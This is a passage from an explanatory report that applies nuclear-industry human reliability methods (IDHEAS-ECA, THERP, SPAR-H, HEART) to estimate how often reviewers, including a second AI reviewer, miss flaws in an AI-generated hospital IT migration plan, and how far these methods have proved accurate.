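- Action execution: they choose the right response but do not carry it out correctly.
- Coordination between teams: each team does its own part, but they fail to work together.

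The analyst includes only the modes that the task involves, and assesses each on the assumption that the earlier ones went well. The NRC lists predicting how a situation will develop as part of understanding, and a judgement step requires this kind of prediction. Decisionmaking includes a go/no-go decision on an action that someone has already specified, which fairly describes approving a plan step.

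Every mode has a base HEP, which depends on three performance shaping factors: how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The tables give a probability for each factor, and the analyst combines them:

base HEP = 1 − (1 − familiarity) × (1 − information) × (1 − complexity)

If none of the three causes any difficulty, the analyst uses a minimum of 0.0001 for detection or action execution and 0.001 for the other modes. Another 17 factors have weights, which the analyst applies as follows:

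HEP for the mode = base HEP × [1 + (weight 1 − 1) + (weight 2 − 1) + …]

A weight of 2 therefore adds 100% of the base HEP, and a weight of 2.2 adds 120%. Together they multiply the base HEP by 3.2, whereas multiplying the weights, as HEART does, would give a factor of 4.4. The analyst can also divide the result by a recovery factor if the person has a real opportunity to notice and correct the error, but the default is 1 and the NRC provides no other values.

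Detection is the main difficulty in step 41 because nothing in the plan mentions the laboratory. The closest entry in the complexity table has a probability of 0.1. It describes detection with no rule, procedure or alarm to prompt it, so the person depends entirely on experience and knowledge. Moving the records is an unusual task, which adds 0.005 for detection and 0.05 each for understanding and decisionmaking. Time pressure has a weight of 2 for detection and understanding, and 1.15 for decisionmaking. Instructions that lack detail have a weight of 2.2 for all three.

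| Failure mode | Base HEP | Multiplied by | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.1045 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| Understanding | 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| Decisionmaking | 0.05 | 2.35 | 0.12 |

The reviewer catches the flaw only if all three go well, so the miss rate is 1 − 0.67 × 0.84 × 0.88, or about 0.51.

This result depends considerably on the analyst's choices. If they consider the situation familiar because the reviewer approves plans every week, the estimate falls to 0.32. If they also count the absence of the laboratory from the plan as missing information under understanding and decisionmaking, it rises from 0.51 to 0.93. But that would be double counting, because the HEP for understanding assumes that detection succeeded, which here means that the reviewer already knows about the analysers.

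The NRC warns analysts about overlaps of this kind. In its example, a procedure offers operators several strategies, and the analyst could count this twice, once as a complex decision and once as a procedure that requires judgement. The NRC recommends assessing the three base factors first and then leaving out any other factor that describes the same difficulty.

Some of the weights are hard to reconcile. If nobody double-checks the reviewer's work, the analyst could record this under staffing, with a weight of 1.1, or under work processes, with a weight of 10 for detection. Adding the larger weight to the calculation for step 41 would raise the HEP for detection to 1.27.

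This is because many of the weights are placeholders. The NRC based its tables on human error data available in July 2019, trusting data from nuclear plant operations most and laboratory experiments with students least. Where studies showed that a factor impairs performance but did not provide usable error rates, it assigned a weight of 1.1 or 1.2. All six staffing weights are 1.1, including the one for a decision-maker who lacks the knowledge to make the decision. That case resembles the hospital's problem at step 41. A reviewer who doesn't know that the analysers use the database, and doesn't ask, will miss the flaw nearly every time, but a weight of 1.1 implies missing it only 10% more often than a colleague who knows.

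The NRC thinks analysts could use IDHEAS-ECA outside the nuclear industry, but that some fields, such as cybersecurity, might need more detailed failure modes or factors. The review of AI-generated plans may well be another such field.

### Two minutes per step

IDHEAS-ECA separates errors of thinking from simply running out of time. The analyst estimates how long the task takes at a normal pace and how long the person has, treats both as uncertain, and calculates the probability that the first exceeds the second. The overall HEP is:

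1 − (1 − probability of a cognitive failure) × (1 − probability of running out of time)

Mistakes that people make because they feel rushed belong in the cognitive part, through the weight for time pressure.

The NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time needed, because a few crews usually take much longer than the rest. An analyst with only a single estimate can use it as the median and set the standard deviation of the logarithm to 0.28, a value from data on control room operators. The 95th percentile is then 1.585 times the median.

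Suppose the hospital gives its reviewer two minutes per step. Suppose also that the median time for a proper check is 1.5 minutes for a lookup step, 3 minutes for a recomputation step and 10 minutes for a judgement step, for which the reviewer may have to phone other departments. These medians are invented for the illustration. The calculation for a lookup step is:

z = ln(2 / 1.5) / 0.28 = 1.03

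The probability that a standard bell curve exceeds 1.03 is about 0.15. The same calculation for the other steps gives:

| Type of step | Median time needed | Probability of needing more than 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 1.5 minutes | 0.15 |
| Recomputation | 3 minutes | 0.93 |
| Judgement | 10 minutes | Almost 1 |

For step 41, the cognitive estimate of 0.51 hardly matters, because the reviewer almost never has time to do the check properly. For a lookup step, if the reviewer would miss 10% of flaws with enough time (THERP's value for a routine check with written materials), the two-minute limit raises the miss rate to about 24%.

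These figures assume that the reviewer approves any step they have not finished checking. In a reactor, running out of time usually means the operators have failed. A hospital can require unfinished steps to stay on hold, so that lack of time causes delays instead of misses. This rule would not help when a reviewer spends 30 seconds on step 41, sees nothing wrong and believes they have finished.

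The reviewer might also save time on easy steps to spend on hard ones, but this would not be enough. Two minutes per step allows 100 minutes for the whole plan, while the median times for its 30 lookup, 10 recomputation and 10 judgement steps add up to 175 minutes. To keep the chance of running out of time at 5% for each step, the hospital would have to allow 1.585 times the median, or more than four and a half hours in total.

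The value of 0.28 may be too low for office work, since the NRC warns that times may vary more outside a control room. Doubling the value to 0.56 would raise the probability for a lookup step from 0.15 to 0.30. The shape of the distributions also affects the result. In one of the manual's examples, a task has a median time of 20 minutes and operators have a median of 30 minutes to do it. The probability of running out of time is 0.003 if the time available follows a lognormal distribution, and 0.025 if it follows a Weibull distribution, another common choice in reliability work, with the same median and 95th percentile.

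The older methods treat time more crudely. HEART has a single multiplier of up to 11. In SPAR-H, inadequate time makes failure certain. The NRC notes that SPAR-H multiplies the HEP by 0.1 for "extra" time and by 0.01 for "expansive" time. Applying these reductions to step 41 would be too optimistic, since a reviewer with plenty of time will still miss the flaw if they spend it rereading the plan.

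### What the methods give for step 41

The main estimates below use the readings that seem to fit step 41 best. The alternatives come from changing one of the analyst's choices.

| Method | Main reading | Estimated miss rate | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | No suitable row | None | None |
| HEART | Complex task, with unfamiliarity and shortage of time | 1 (capped from 1.25) | 0.70 as a simple task given scant attention; 0.16 as a routine task |
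| INTENT | Poor judgement because of excessive task demands | 0.15 | 0.03 as a checker who tolerates a discrepancy |
| SPAR-H | Diagnosis, with three adverse factors | 0.34 | 0.50 without the correction; 0.25 if stress is part of complexity; 0.05 as action |
| IDHEAS-ECA | No cue, unusual situation, time pressure and instructions that lack detail | 0.51 with enough time | 0.32 as a familiar situation; almost 1 with two minutes |

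The estimates run from 0.03 to 1. In the first three methods that produce a number, the choice of category affects the result most. HEART's nominal HEP is eight times as high for a complex task as for a routine one, and SPAR-H's is ten times as high for diagnosis as for action. The SPAR-H estimate varies only between 0.25 and 0.34 depending on whether stress is counted separately. The NRC reports a similar pattern from studies in which several analysts assessed the same events. Whichever method they used, an important reason their answers differed was that they had described the task and its context differently before calculating anything.

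The rule for combining conditions matters most when the HEP is already high. For a complex task, HEART's inputs are a nominal HEP of 0.16 and effects of 2.6 and 3. Multiplying them gives 1.25. Adding the effects as in IDHEAS-ECA gives 0.74, and multiplying the odds as in SPAR-H gives 0.60. For a routine task with a nominal HEP of 0.02 and the same effects, the three rules give 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14.

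## Allowing for second reviewers and misses that occur together

All of these estimates are for one reviewer working alone. A hospital that cannot accept a miss rate of 10% could ask a second person to review the plan, and carry out a step only if both approve it. If each reviewer misses 10% of flaws, together they will probably miss more than the 1% we get by multiplying the two rates.

Suppose both reviewers see the same 1,000 flawed steps. The first reviewer misses 100, and the pair misses only those of the 100 that the second reviewer also misses. That number will be 10 only if the second reviewer's miss rate on those 100 steps is 10%, the same as on flawed steps in general. But the second reviewer may check a step less carefully after learning that a colleague approved it, or may share the mistaken belief that led to the approval. Even if the two never speak, the 100 steps probably include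 most of the flaws that are hardest to see.

The correct calculation is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

The last term is the second reviewer's conditional miss rate. It equals their ordinary miss rate only if the two reviewers' misses are independent.

### THERP's five levels of dependence

THERP has an equation for the conditional miss rate at each of its five levels of dependence. In the equations, k is the miss rate the second reviewer would have if the two reviews were independent. The last two columns assume that both reviewers have a miss rate of 0.1.

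| Level of dependence | Conditional miss rate | Value when k = 0.1 | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

At high dependence, the second reviewer catches fewer than half of the flaws that the first reviewer missed. THERP's checking table gives nearly the same result, with a nominal HEP of 0.5 for a second checker. An analyst who starts from that 0.5 should not also apply the high-dependence equation, because that would count the same effect twice and raise the value to 0.75.

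In the draft handbook that the NRC published in 1980, Swain and Guttmann explain how they chose the three middle levels. They wanted believable answers for the usual range of errors in nuclear plants and considered several ways of dividing the distance between k and 1. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it made joint failures look too rare. For two tasks with an HEP of 0.003 each, it gave a joint probability of only 0.00004 at low dependence. They also rejected a division into four roughly equal parts, because even low dependence then gave a conditional HEP of about 0.25. They settled on about 5%, 15% and 50% of the distance, called these "interim values", and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem.

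Reviewers miss flaws far more often than operators make most of the errors that Swain and Guttmann had in mind. At a miss rate of 0.1, the three scales would give these conditional miss rates:

| Level of dependence | Scale they adopted | Logarithmic scale | Four equal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.145 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Moderate | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| High | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

If the handbook had used a different scale, an analyst who judged two reviewers to have "moderate" dependence could therefore have got any value from 0.23 to 0.55.

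The equations can also give different answers depending on who goes first. Suppose that one reviewer misses 10% of flaws, a colleague misses 30%, and their dependence is moderate. The pair misses 4% of flaws (0.1 × 0.4) if the better reviewer goes first, and 7% (0.3 × 0.23) if the colleague does. The order could matter if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict, but if they work separately, it cannot affect how many flaws both of them miss. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, point out that THERP's equations are consistent with Bayes' rule, the basic law relating conditional probabilities, only when the two error probabilities are equal.

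### Choosing a level for two reviewers

SPAR-H uses the same five levels. The analyst chooses one by considering whether the two actions involve the same crew, are close in time and in the same location, and whether new cues appear between them. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, advise analysts not to apply these criteria mechanically. They think dependence arises mainly when people carry a mistaken understanding of the situation from one action to the next. A slip by someone who understands the situation correctly makes another error no more likely, but someone who has misunderstood it is likely to make further errors until something corrects the misunderstanding.

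How much a second reviewer helps therefore depends on why the first one missed the flaw. At step 12, which sets the wrong retention period for X-ray images, the first reviewer might open the policy and read the wrong line. A second reviewer who opens the policy has a good chance of reading the right one. But if everyone in the IT department believes that the hospital keeps X-rays for seven years, both reviewers may skip checking the policy. At step 41, which shuts down the old database too early, two IT reviewers who have never heard of the laboratory's analysers will almost certainly both miss the flaw.

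Having different people do the two reviews does not by itself prevent misses from occurring together. In *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA*, Whaley, Boring and colleagues (2007) note that a second checker who shares the operator's mindset is not truly independent. They add that errors can be dependent even when years apart, for example if different crews follow the same unsafe workaround because management allows it.

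According to Whaley and Kelly, the best way to break dependence is new information that changes how someone understands the situation. In their example, a reactor was losing cooling water during a shutdown. The operators noticed within 17 minutes, but the analysts also had to consider what would have happened if the operators had missed it. As the water level fell, the pumps would have begun to malfunction and set off alarms, which would have forced the operators to reconsider. Whaley and Kelly therefore treat a later failure to add water as independent of the earlier failure to notice the loss.

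Plan reviewers get no such alarm, because the plan isn't carried out until they approve it. The new information has to come from the second reviewer. Someone from the laboratory would know about the analysers, so they might catch the flaw in step 41 even after several IT staff had approved the plan.

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) describes a newer method for dependence, designed to work with IDHEAS-ECA, that requires analysts to spell out this kind of reasoning. The analyst identifies how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action. The failure might leave less time, use up shared resources or mislead people about what is happening. In the detailed version, the analyst adds these changes to the performance shaping factors and recalculates the second HEP. For example, if the hospital marks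 each step "approved" before the second review, the analyst would consider how the mark affects the second reviewer's attention.

Both methods can count the same effect twice. If two reviewers are short of time and the analyst has already raised both miss rates to account for this, Whaley and Kelly would not usually also adjust for dependence.

### Third and fourth reviewers

Under SPAR-H, if a checker's failure would be the third error in a sequence, the analyst has to assume at least moderate dependence, or at least high dependence if it would be the fourth. The analyst can choose a lower level only by documenting a compelling reason.

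In plan review, the flaw itself is the first error and the first reviewer's miss is the second. The rule then requires at least moderate dependence for the second reviewer and at least high dependence for the third. SPAR-H groups a fourth checker with the third, so the same minimum applies. If each reviewer would miss 10% of flaws alone, the lowest joint miss rates are:

| Number of reviewers | Independent misses | With SPAR-H's minimum dependence |
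|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.007 |

If misses were independent, each extra reviewer would cut the joint miss rate to a tenth of its previous value, but under the rule the third and fourth reviewers each cut it only by about half.

Whaley and Kelly found that analysts were applying the rule too widely. They limit it to checkers who stand over an operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator makes dependence likely, such as colleagues who trust each other and do not use a form for the check. Two hospital reviewers at separate desks do not meet these conditions. The rule might still be a reason not to multiply 0.1 by itself four times, but there is no particular reason to trust the figures in the last column for plan review.

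### Setting a floor under the joint probability

Analysts sometimes respond to implausibly small joint probabilities by setting a minimum. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) traces the practice to NUREG-1792, a guide to good practice in HRA. The guide suggests that the combined probability of all the human failures in an accident sequence should not fall below about 0.00001 without justification. The minimum is meant to cover unusual events that analysts leave out but that could disable several safeguards at once, such as an operator having a heart attack. Some later guides lowered it to 0.000001. Presley and colleagues say that neither value has a particular technical basis.

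A floor keeps risk assessment software from discarding potentially serious sequences before anyone reviews them. The software discards sequences with very low probabilities, and an analyst who wrongly assumes that several failures are independent could underestimate an important sequence's probability enough for it to be dropped. A floor also allows for influences that HRA methods do not model well, such as a poor safety culture.

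Presley and colleagues object to applying a floor everywhere, partly because it can count one cause many times. Suppose two accident sequences each have a joint human error probability below 0.00001, and the analyst raises both to a floor of 0.00001. Together they contribute 0.00002. But if the floor represents the chance of a heart attack, the same heart attack could cause both sequences, and the correct total is 0.00001. A floor can also make a sequence with two or three chances of recovery and one with four or five look equally dangerous, and it gives the plant no information about what to improve.

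They recommend leaving the floor out of the main calculation and adding it in a sensitivity study. If adding the floor would not change the decision, the analyst can stop there. If it would, the analyst should examine the sequences responsible and work out whether anything could really cause all of those failures together.

The usual floors are far too low to affect plan review. Even if reviewers missed flaws independently, it would take five of them, each with a miss rate of 0.1, to bring the joint miss rate down to 0.00001. A hospital would need to base its floor on its own circumstances. For instance, if 5% of the flaws in its plans depend on facts that nobody in the IT department knows, adding more IT reviewers will never bring the joint miss rate much below 5%.

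### Flaws that are hard for everyone to see

Misses can coincide even if the reviewers never confer or see each other's verdicts. Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write two versions of a program. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe experiments in which such programs did not fail independently. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, we can't conclude that both fail together on only one in a million.

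Probabilistic models by Littlewood and others explain this by how much inputs differ in difficulty. If one version fails on an input, that is evidence that the input is hard to handle, so the other version is also more likely to fail on it. The same applies to reviewers, with flaws in place of inputs. The joint miss rate is:

P(both miss) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pA and pB are the two reviewers' average miss rates, and θA and θB are their probabilities of missing a particular flaw. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the flaws that are hard for one reviewer to catch tend to be hard for the other.

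For example, suppose that reviewers miss 90% of flaws (the easy ones) only 1% of the time, but miss the other 10% of flaws 91% of the time. Each reviewer's average miss rate is:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1

If two reviewers work separately, the probability that both miss a flaw is:

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 0.083

A second reviewer therefore lowers the miss rate only from 10% to 8.3%. The second reviewer misses 83% of the flaws that get past the first, because nearly all of those flaws are hard ones. This is well above THERP's 55% for high dependence, although neither reviewer has influenced the other. Three reviewers together would miss 7.5% of flaws, and it would take 25 to bring the joint miss rate below 1%.

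These figures show an extreme case. If reviewers missed half of all flaws 5% of the time and the other half 15% of the time, the average miss rate would still be 10%, but two reviewers would both miss only 1.25% of flaws. A hospital that knows only the average cannot tell which case it is in without measuring how often two reviewers miss the same flaws, as studies of double-checking in hospitals have tried to do.

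The covariance can also be negative. Suppose that a laboratory manager joins the IT reviewer, and that each of them finds a different 10% of flaws hard. Each still misses 91% of their own hard flaws and 1% of the rest. The joint miss rate is then:

0.1 × 0.91 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.91 + 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.0019

This pair misses about 0.2% of flaws, one-fifth of the 1% expected if their misses were independent. THERP cannot represent negative dependence, because its lowest level is zero dependence. Herberger and Boring want HRA to include negative dependence for this reason. For the hospital, replacing the second IT reviewer with the laboratory manager would lower the joint miss rate from 8.3% to 0.2%, even though each of the two misses 10% of flaws when working alone.

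### Testing THERP's levels against experimental data

Analysts have used THERP's dependence equations unchanged for over 40 years. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) tried to estimate the degree of dependence from errors people actually made. They presented their preliminary results in July 2026 at PSAM 18, a risk assessment conference.

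They began by combining the five equations into one:

conditional HEP = a + (1 − a) × k

The degree of dependence, a, is 0 for zero dependence, 5% for low, 14.3% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. If c is the proportion of people who fail a later action among those who failed an earlier one, then:

a = (c − k) / (1 − k)

If the result is negative, Yang and Park set it to zero.

The data came from student operators who raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. Professional operators had also used simplified simulators like this one, but they rarely made errors. In one pair of actions, 5 of 15 students failed the earlier action, and 1 of those 5 also failed the later one, so c is 0.2. With k set at 0.001, SPAR-H's nominal HEP for an action, the degree of dependence is 19.9%.

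Yang and Park give eight pairs as examples, with estimates from 20% to 100%. All are higher than THERP's value for moderate dependence, and five are above or roughly equal to its 50% value for high dependence. They conclude that a single level cannot adequately describe how dependent human actions are.

However, the estimates are too uncertain to replace THERP's values. Each is based on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two joint failures. One of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single student who failed both actions. The eight examples also probably make dependence look stronger than it usually is, because all of them include at least one joint failure, and a pair without any would have given an estimate of zero.

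The value of k may inflate the estimates further. A nominal HEP of 0.001 describes a trained operator in normal conditions, but these students failed some actions far more often. In one example, a third of the students failed the later action overall. The degree of dependence is 53% with k at 0.001 and falls to 30% with k at 0.33. Yang and Park avoided using the observed failure rates because earlier errors might already have raised them, so the best estimate may lie between the two.

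Yang and Park also tested six features that might make dependence stronger or weaker. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the display, 40 points lower when they were different types of task, and 22 points lower when the errors differed in type. It was 28 points higher when the actions involved different kinds of mental activity. They suggest this is because operators often do such actions as successive parts of one job, such as diagnosing a problem and then acting on it. Together, the six features explained only 36.5% of the variation in dependence.

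The same student performed both actions in each trial, so the results are better evidence of whether one reviewer's misses tend to occur together than of whether a second reviewer would catch them.

### An AI system as the second reviewer

If two people from the same department tend to miss the same flaws, an AI system might seem a better second reviewer. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that even a mediocre AI system can make work safer if it makes different errors from people. For example, an AI system does not get tired or come to accept dangerous shortcuts after months of routine work. Radpour was responding to a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers considered current models unsafe to deploy because none had identified more than 70% of hazards.

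Radpour calculates how often a person and an AI system would both miss a hazard, assuming their errors are independent. If the person misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If the person is tired and misses 50%, both miss 15%. Radpour acknowledges that the situation is most dangerous when errors become correlated, for instance because people defer to the AI when it is wrong, but does not calculate how often both would miss a hazard in that case.

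THERP's equations can provide a rough idea. For the person who misses 20% of hazards alone, the results are:

| Level of dependence | AI's conditional miss rate | Both miss | Improvement over the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.30 | 6% | 14 percentage points |
| Low | 0.335 | 6.7% | 13.3 points |
| Moderate | 0.40 | 8% | 12 points |
| High | 0.65 | 13% | 7 points |
| Complete | 1 | 20% | None |

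Radpour's argument holds up fairly well under moderate dependence, but high dependence halves the benefit. The equations are less suitable for the tired person, because high dependence would give a joint miss rate of 32.5%, which is impossible if the AI misses only 30% of hazards in total. The AI's miss rate on hazards the person misses can't exceed its overall miss rate divided by the person's, which is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 here. Herberger and Boring point out this kind of limit.

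The AI also helps only if the person acts on its warnings. If the person dismisses a third of the correct ones, the pair's 6% miss rate rises to 10.7%. A person who relies on the AI may also review less carefully. With independent errors, the person could miss up to 67% of hazards before the pair did worse than the person originally did alone. With high dependence, this limit falls to 31%.

Radpour cites a study in which AI support reduced doctors' diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That is a large improvement, but the error rate was still 55% of what it had been. The two percentages don't show whether errors persisted because the AI made the same errors as the doctors, made errors of its own, or gave correct advice that the doctors ignored.

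AI-generated plans pose a further problem that Radpour's laboratory example does not, because one AI system writes the plan and another reviews it. If both use the same model and the same documents, they may well make the same mistakes. A reviewer that uses the same model could still catch the flaw in step 23 by calculating the copying time. It would probably miss the flaw in step 41 if none of its documents mention the laboratory's analysers. To catch that flaw, it would need new information, such as a log of the devices that connect to the database.

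A second reviewer of any kind will also raise false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps and their errors are independent, between them they will reject 9.75%. In a plan with 49 sound steps, this raises the average number of mistaken rejections from 2.5 to 4.8. If most warnings are mistaken, the hospital's staff have good reason to start dismissing them, though Radpour regards false alarms as mere "operational friction" compared with missed hazards.

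### From the miss rate to the whole plan

Each of the plan's 50 steps has a 2% chance of being flawed. If the steps are independent and the miss rate is m:

P(at least one undetected flaw) = 1 − (1 − 0.02 × m)⁵⁰

As before, a single reviewer with a miss rate of 0.02, 0.1 or 0.5 has a 2%, 9.5% or 39.5% chance of letting a flaw through. A second reviewer lowers the 9.5% by an amount that depends on how often the two miss the same flaws:

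| Who reviews the plan | Miss rate | Chance of at least one undetected flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Two, with independent misses | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Two, with low dependence | 0.0145 | 1.4% |
| Two, with moderate dependence | 0.023 | 2.3% |
| Two, with high dependence | 0.055 | 5.4% |
| Two, with the easy and hard flaws described above | 0.083 | 8.0% |

One reviewer's successive misses may also depend on each other. The reviewer might be tired all afternoon, or hold a mistaken belief that affects several steps. If the plan wrongly relies on a seven-year retention period in three places, a reviewer who thinks seven years is correct will probably miss all three flaws.

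If the average miss rate stays at 10%, this kind of dependence lowers the chance that a plan contains an undetected flaw. In the extreme case, a reviewer catches every flaw in 90% of plans and approves the other 10% without reading them. Their average miss rate is still 10%, but the chance of at least one undetected flaw is 0.1 × (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) = 6.4%, compared with 9.5% if their misses are independent. The NRC's 1980 draft describes the same effect for any series of tasks that must all succeed.

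The average number of undetected flaws is 0.1 per plan in both cases, so the plans that go wrong contain more flaws when misses occur together. The chance of two or more undetected flaws in a plan rises from 0.5% to 2.6%. This could matter a lot if the flaws make each other worse. If the copy in step 23 takes longer than planned and step 41 shuts down the old database before the copy finishes, staff may be unable to find some records in either system.

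The average might not stay at 10%, though. Suppose that a plan has two flaws and the reviewer's misses are highly dependent. If they miss one flaw, their chance of missing the next rises to 0.55. In the 1980 draft, catching the first flaw also lowers the chance of missing the next, from 0.1 to 0.05. The two effects balance:

0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1

Kichline and colleagues say that current practice does not lower the probability of an error after an earlier success. An analyst who follows this practice would use 0.1 instead of 0.05 for the probability of missing the second flaw after the reviewer catches the first, which would raise the overall probability of missing the second flaw to 0.145. This is deliberately cautious for a reactor, but it would overstate the average miss rate of a reviewer who has good and bad days.

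A second reviewer helps much more when misses cluster because of the reviewer than when they cluster because of the flaws. If someone misses 10% of flaws because they approve one plan in ten without reading it, a colleague with the same habit will usually do so on different plans, and together they will miss 1%. If the first reviewer misses 10% because one flaw in ten depends on something that nobody in their department knows, a colleague in that department will miss the same 10%.

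## How accurate the estimates have proved in industry

A calculation for two reviewers, or for a whole plan, can be no better than the miss rates that go into it. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested HRA methods by comparing the errors they predicted with what people did.

*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) compares testing these methods with testing ways of grading essays. Two analysts who agree on a human error probability (HEP) may both be wrong, just as two teachers who give an essay the same grade may both have misjudged how much the student knows. An analyst who always estimates double the true HEP gets every value wrong but still ranks the tasks correctly. Good results on one kind of test are therefore weak evidence of how a method would do on the others.

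### How close the estimates come to the true values

Barry Kirwan, a British human reliability specialist, and his colleagues published the best-known test in three parts in 1996 and 1997. It covered THERP, HEART and JHEDI (Justified Human Error Data Information), a quick screening method for nuclear plants. Thirty assessors, ten for each method, estimated HEPs for 30 tasks whose real error rates Kirwan already knew.

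On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the true value, with a range of 60% to 87%, according to *Estimating the impact of label design*, a study that applies HEART to medication errors. The highest figure for HEART was 76.67% (23 of 30 tasks). *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), written for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that none of the three methods outperformed the others and that all were reasonably accurate.

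Accuracy within a factor of 10 is a lenient standard for a miss rate. An estimate of 0.1 meets it if the true rate is anywhere from 0.01 to 1, so such an estimate can fail only by being more than 10 times too high. If an analyst told a hospital that its reviewer misses one flaw in ten, the estimate would count as accurate even if the reviewer missed every flaw.

A short calculation gives an idea of how the estimates would do against stricter standards. Assume that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and are as likely to be too high as too low. If 72% of estimates are within a factor of 10, then:

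- about 39% are within a factor of 3
- about 55% are within a factor of 5
- it takes a factor of about 33 to include 90% of them.

THERP gives its checking values an error factor of 5, which should cover about 90% of workplaces. On these assumptions, a factor of 5 would cover little more than half of the estimates. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the second also reflects any mistakes Kirwan's assessors made in choosing and adjusting the values. But an analyst estimating a reviewer's miss rate can make the same mistakes, so the wider range is probably more realistic.

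A second test used examinations of nuclear plant operators. *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, 1995) evaluated a shortened version of THERP that Swain had designed for the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program (ASEP). Licensed operators in the United States have to requalify on a simulator, where an examiner creates faults and decides whether each operator passes or fails certain critical tasks. The examination reports covered 4,071 critical tasks, of which operators failed 45, or 1.1%.

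Gore and colleagues first planned to sort the tasks into categories and calculate a failure rate for each, but 45 failures were too few. With 20 categories, for instance, each would have had about two failures on average. Instead, they estimated ASEP values for a random sample of 162 tasks and compared the average with the overall failure rate. They also estimated values for all 45 failed tasks, since the random sample could be expected to include only about two of them.

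On average, the ASEP estimates were about twice the observed failure rate. Nearly all the excess came from the larger estimates, while the smaller ones showed little or no bias. Swain intended ASEP to be "somewhat conservative" to allow for sources of error that an analyst might overlook, so a factor of two is a good result.

This does not mean that THERP's checking values, which are also large, are too high. An ASEP estimate combines the probabilities of several subtasks, so a high total may come from adding up several cautious values, whereas THERP's 0.1 for a routine check is a single value from a table. The examination tested only what operators do after someone has diagnosed the problem, and Gore and colleagues did not examine whether operators perform as well in real accidents. The examination reports contained almost nothing about each plant's controls and procedures, so licence examiners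 supplied the missing details from experience.

A third test included problems that operators had to diagnose. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, describe how nine teams of analysts predicted the performance of four crews, each with five licensed operators, on a training simulator at an American nuclear plant. Two teams used ASEP, two used SPAR-H, and two used ATHEANA, a method in which analysts describe how an accident might mislead the operators. The other three used combinations of methods that included parts of THERP. The researchers defined failure strictly, usually as not completing an action within a set time, and collected results for four events:

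| Event | Crews that failed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2A: loss of cooling water to plant components and of seal water to the coolant pumps | 4 of 4 | Very difficult |
| 1C: action after a loss of feedwater followed by a ruptured steam generator tube | 3 of 4 | Difficult |
| 1A: another action in the same scenario | 0 of 4 | Fairly difficult to difficult |
| 3A: action after a ruptured tube with no complications | 0 of 3 | Easy |

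Many teams underestimated the human error probability (HEP) of event 2A. Liao and colleagues think some of these teams had not analysed the scenario closely enough to understand how it would unfold, while others had made unsuitable assumptions after interviewing plant staff.

With so few crews, the study can detect only large errors in the estimates. Four crews would all succeed about a quarter of the time if each had a 30% chance of failing (0.7⁴ = 0.24), and would all fail just as often if each had a 70% chance of failing. Liao and colleagues therefore judged the methods mainly by whether the teams had correctly predicted what would make each event difficult.

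The ASEP comparison and the US study found opposite errors. Estimates tended to be too high when operators had to act on a diagnosis they already had, and too low when analysts had not understood what made a situation difficult. Step 41 of the hospital's plan, which shuts down the old database while the laboratory's analysers still depend on it, is closer to the second case. An analyst who did not know about the analysers would see an ordinary shutdown and assign the reviewer a low miss rate.

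### Whether riskier tasks get higher values

The methods do better at ranking tasks. In Kirwan's test, the estimates as a whole correlated significantly with the true values, and so did those of 23 individual assessors. Gore and colleagues found that operators were more likely to have failed tasks with higher ASEP values. At a significance level of about 1%, they rejected the hypothesis that the values were unrelated to the true failure probabilities.

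In the US study, most methods ranked the four events in the right order, except that some reversed the two hardest. All nine teams identified event 3A as the easiest. But the correct order was partly a matter of judgement, because no crew failed 1A or 3A and the researchers ranked those two by how much trouble the crews had with them.

A good ranking is easier to achieve when the tasks differ greatly. Kirwan's results can be used to estimate how greatly. Suppose that an analyst's estimates vary around the true values as in the earlier calculation, with the error on one task independent of the error on the next:

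| True difference between two HEPs | Chance that the analyst ranks them correctly |
|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 59% |
| Factor of 10 | 78% |
| Factor of 50 | 90% |
| Factor of 100 | 94% |

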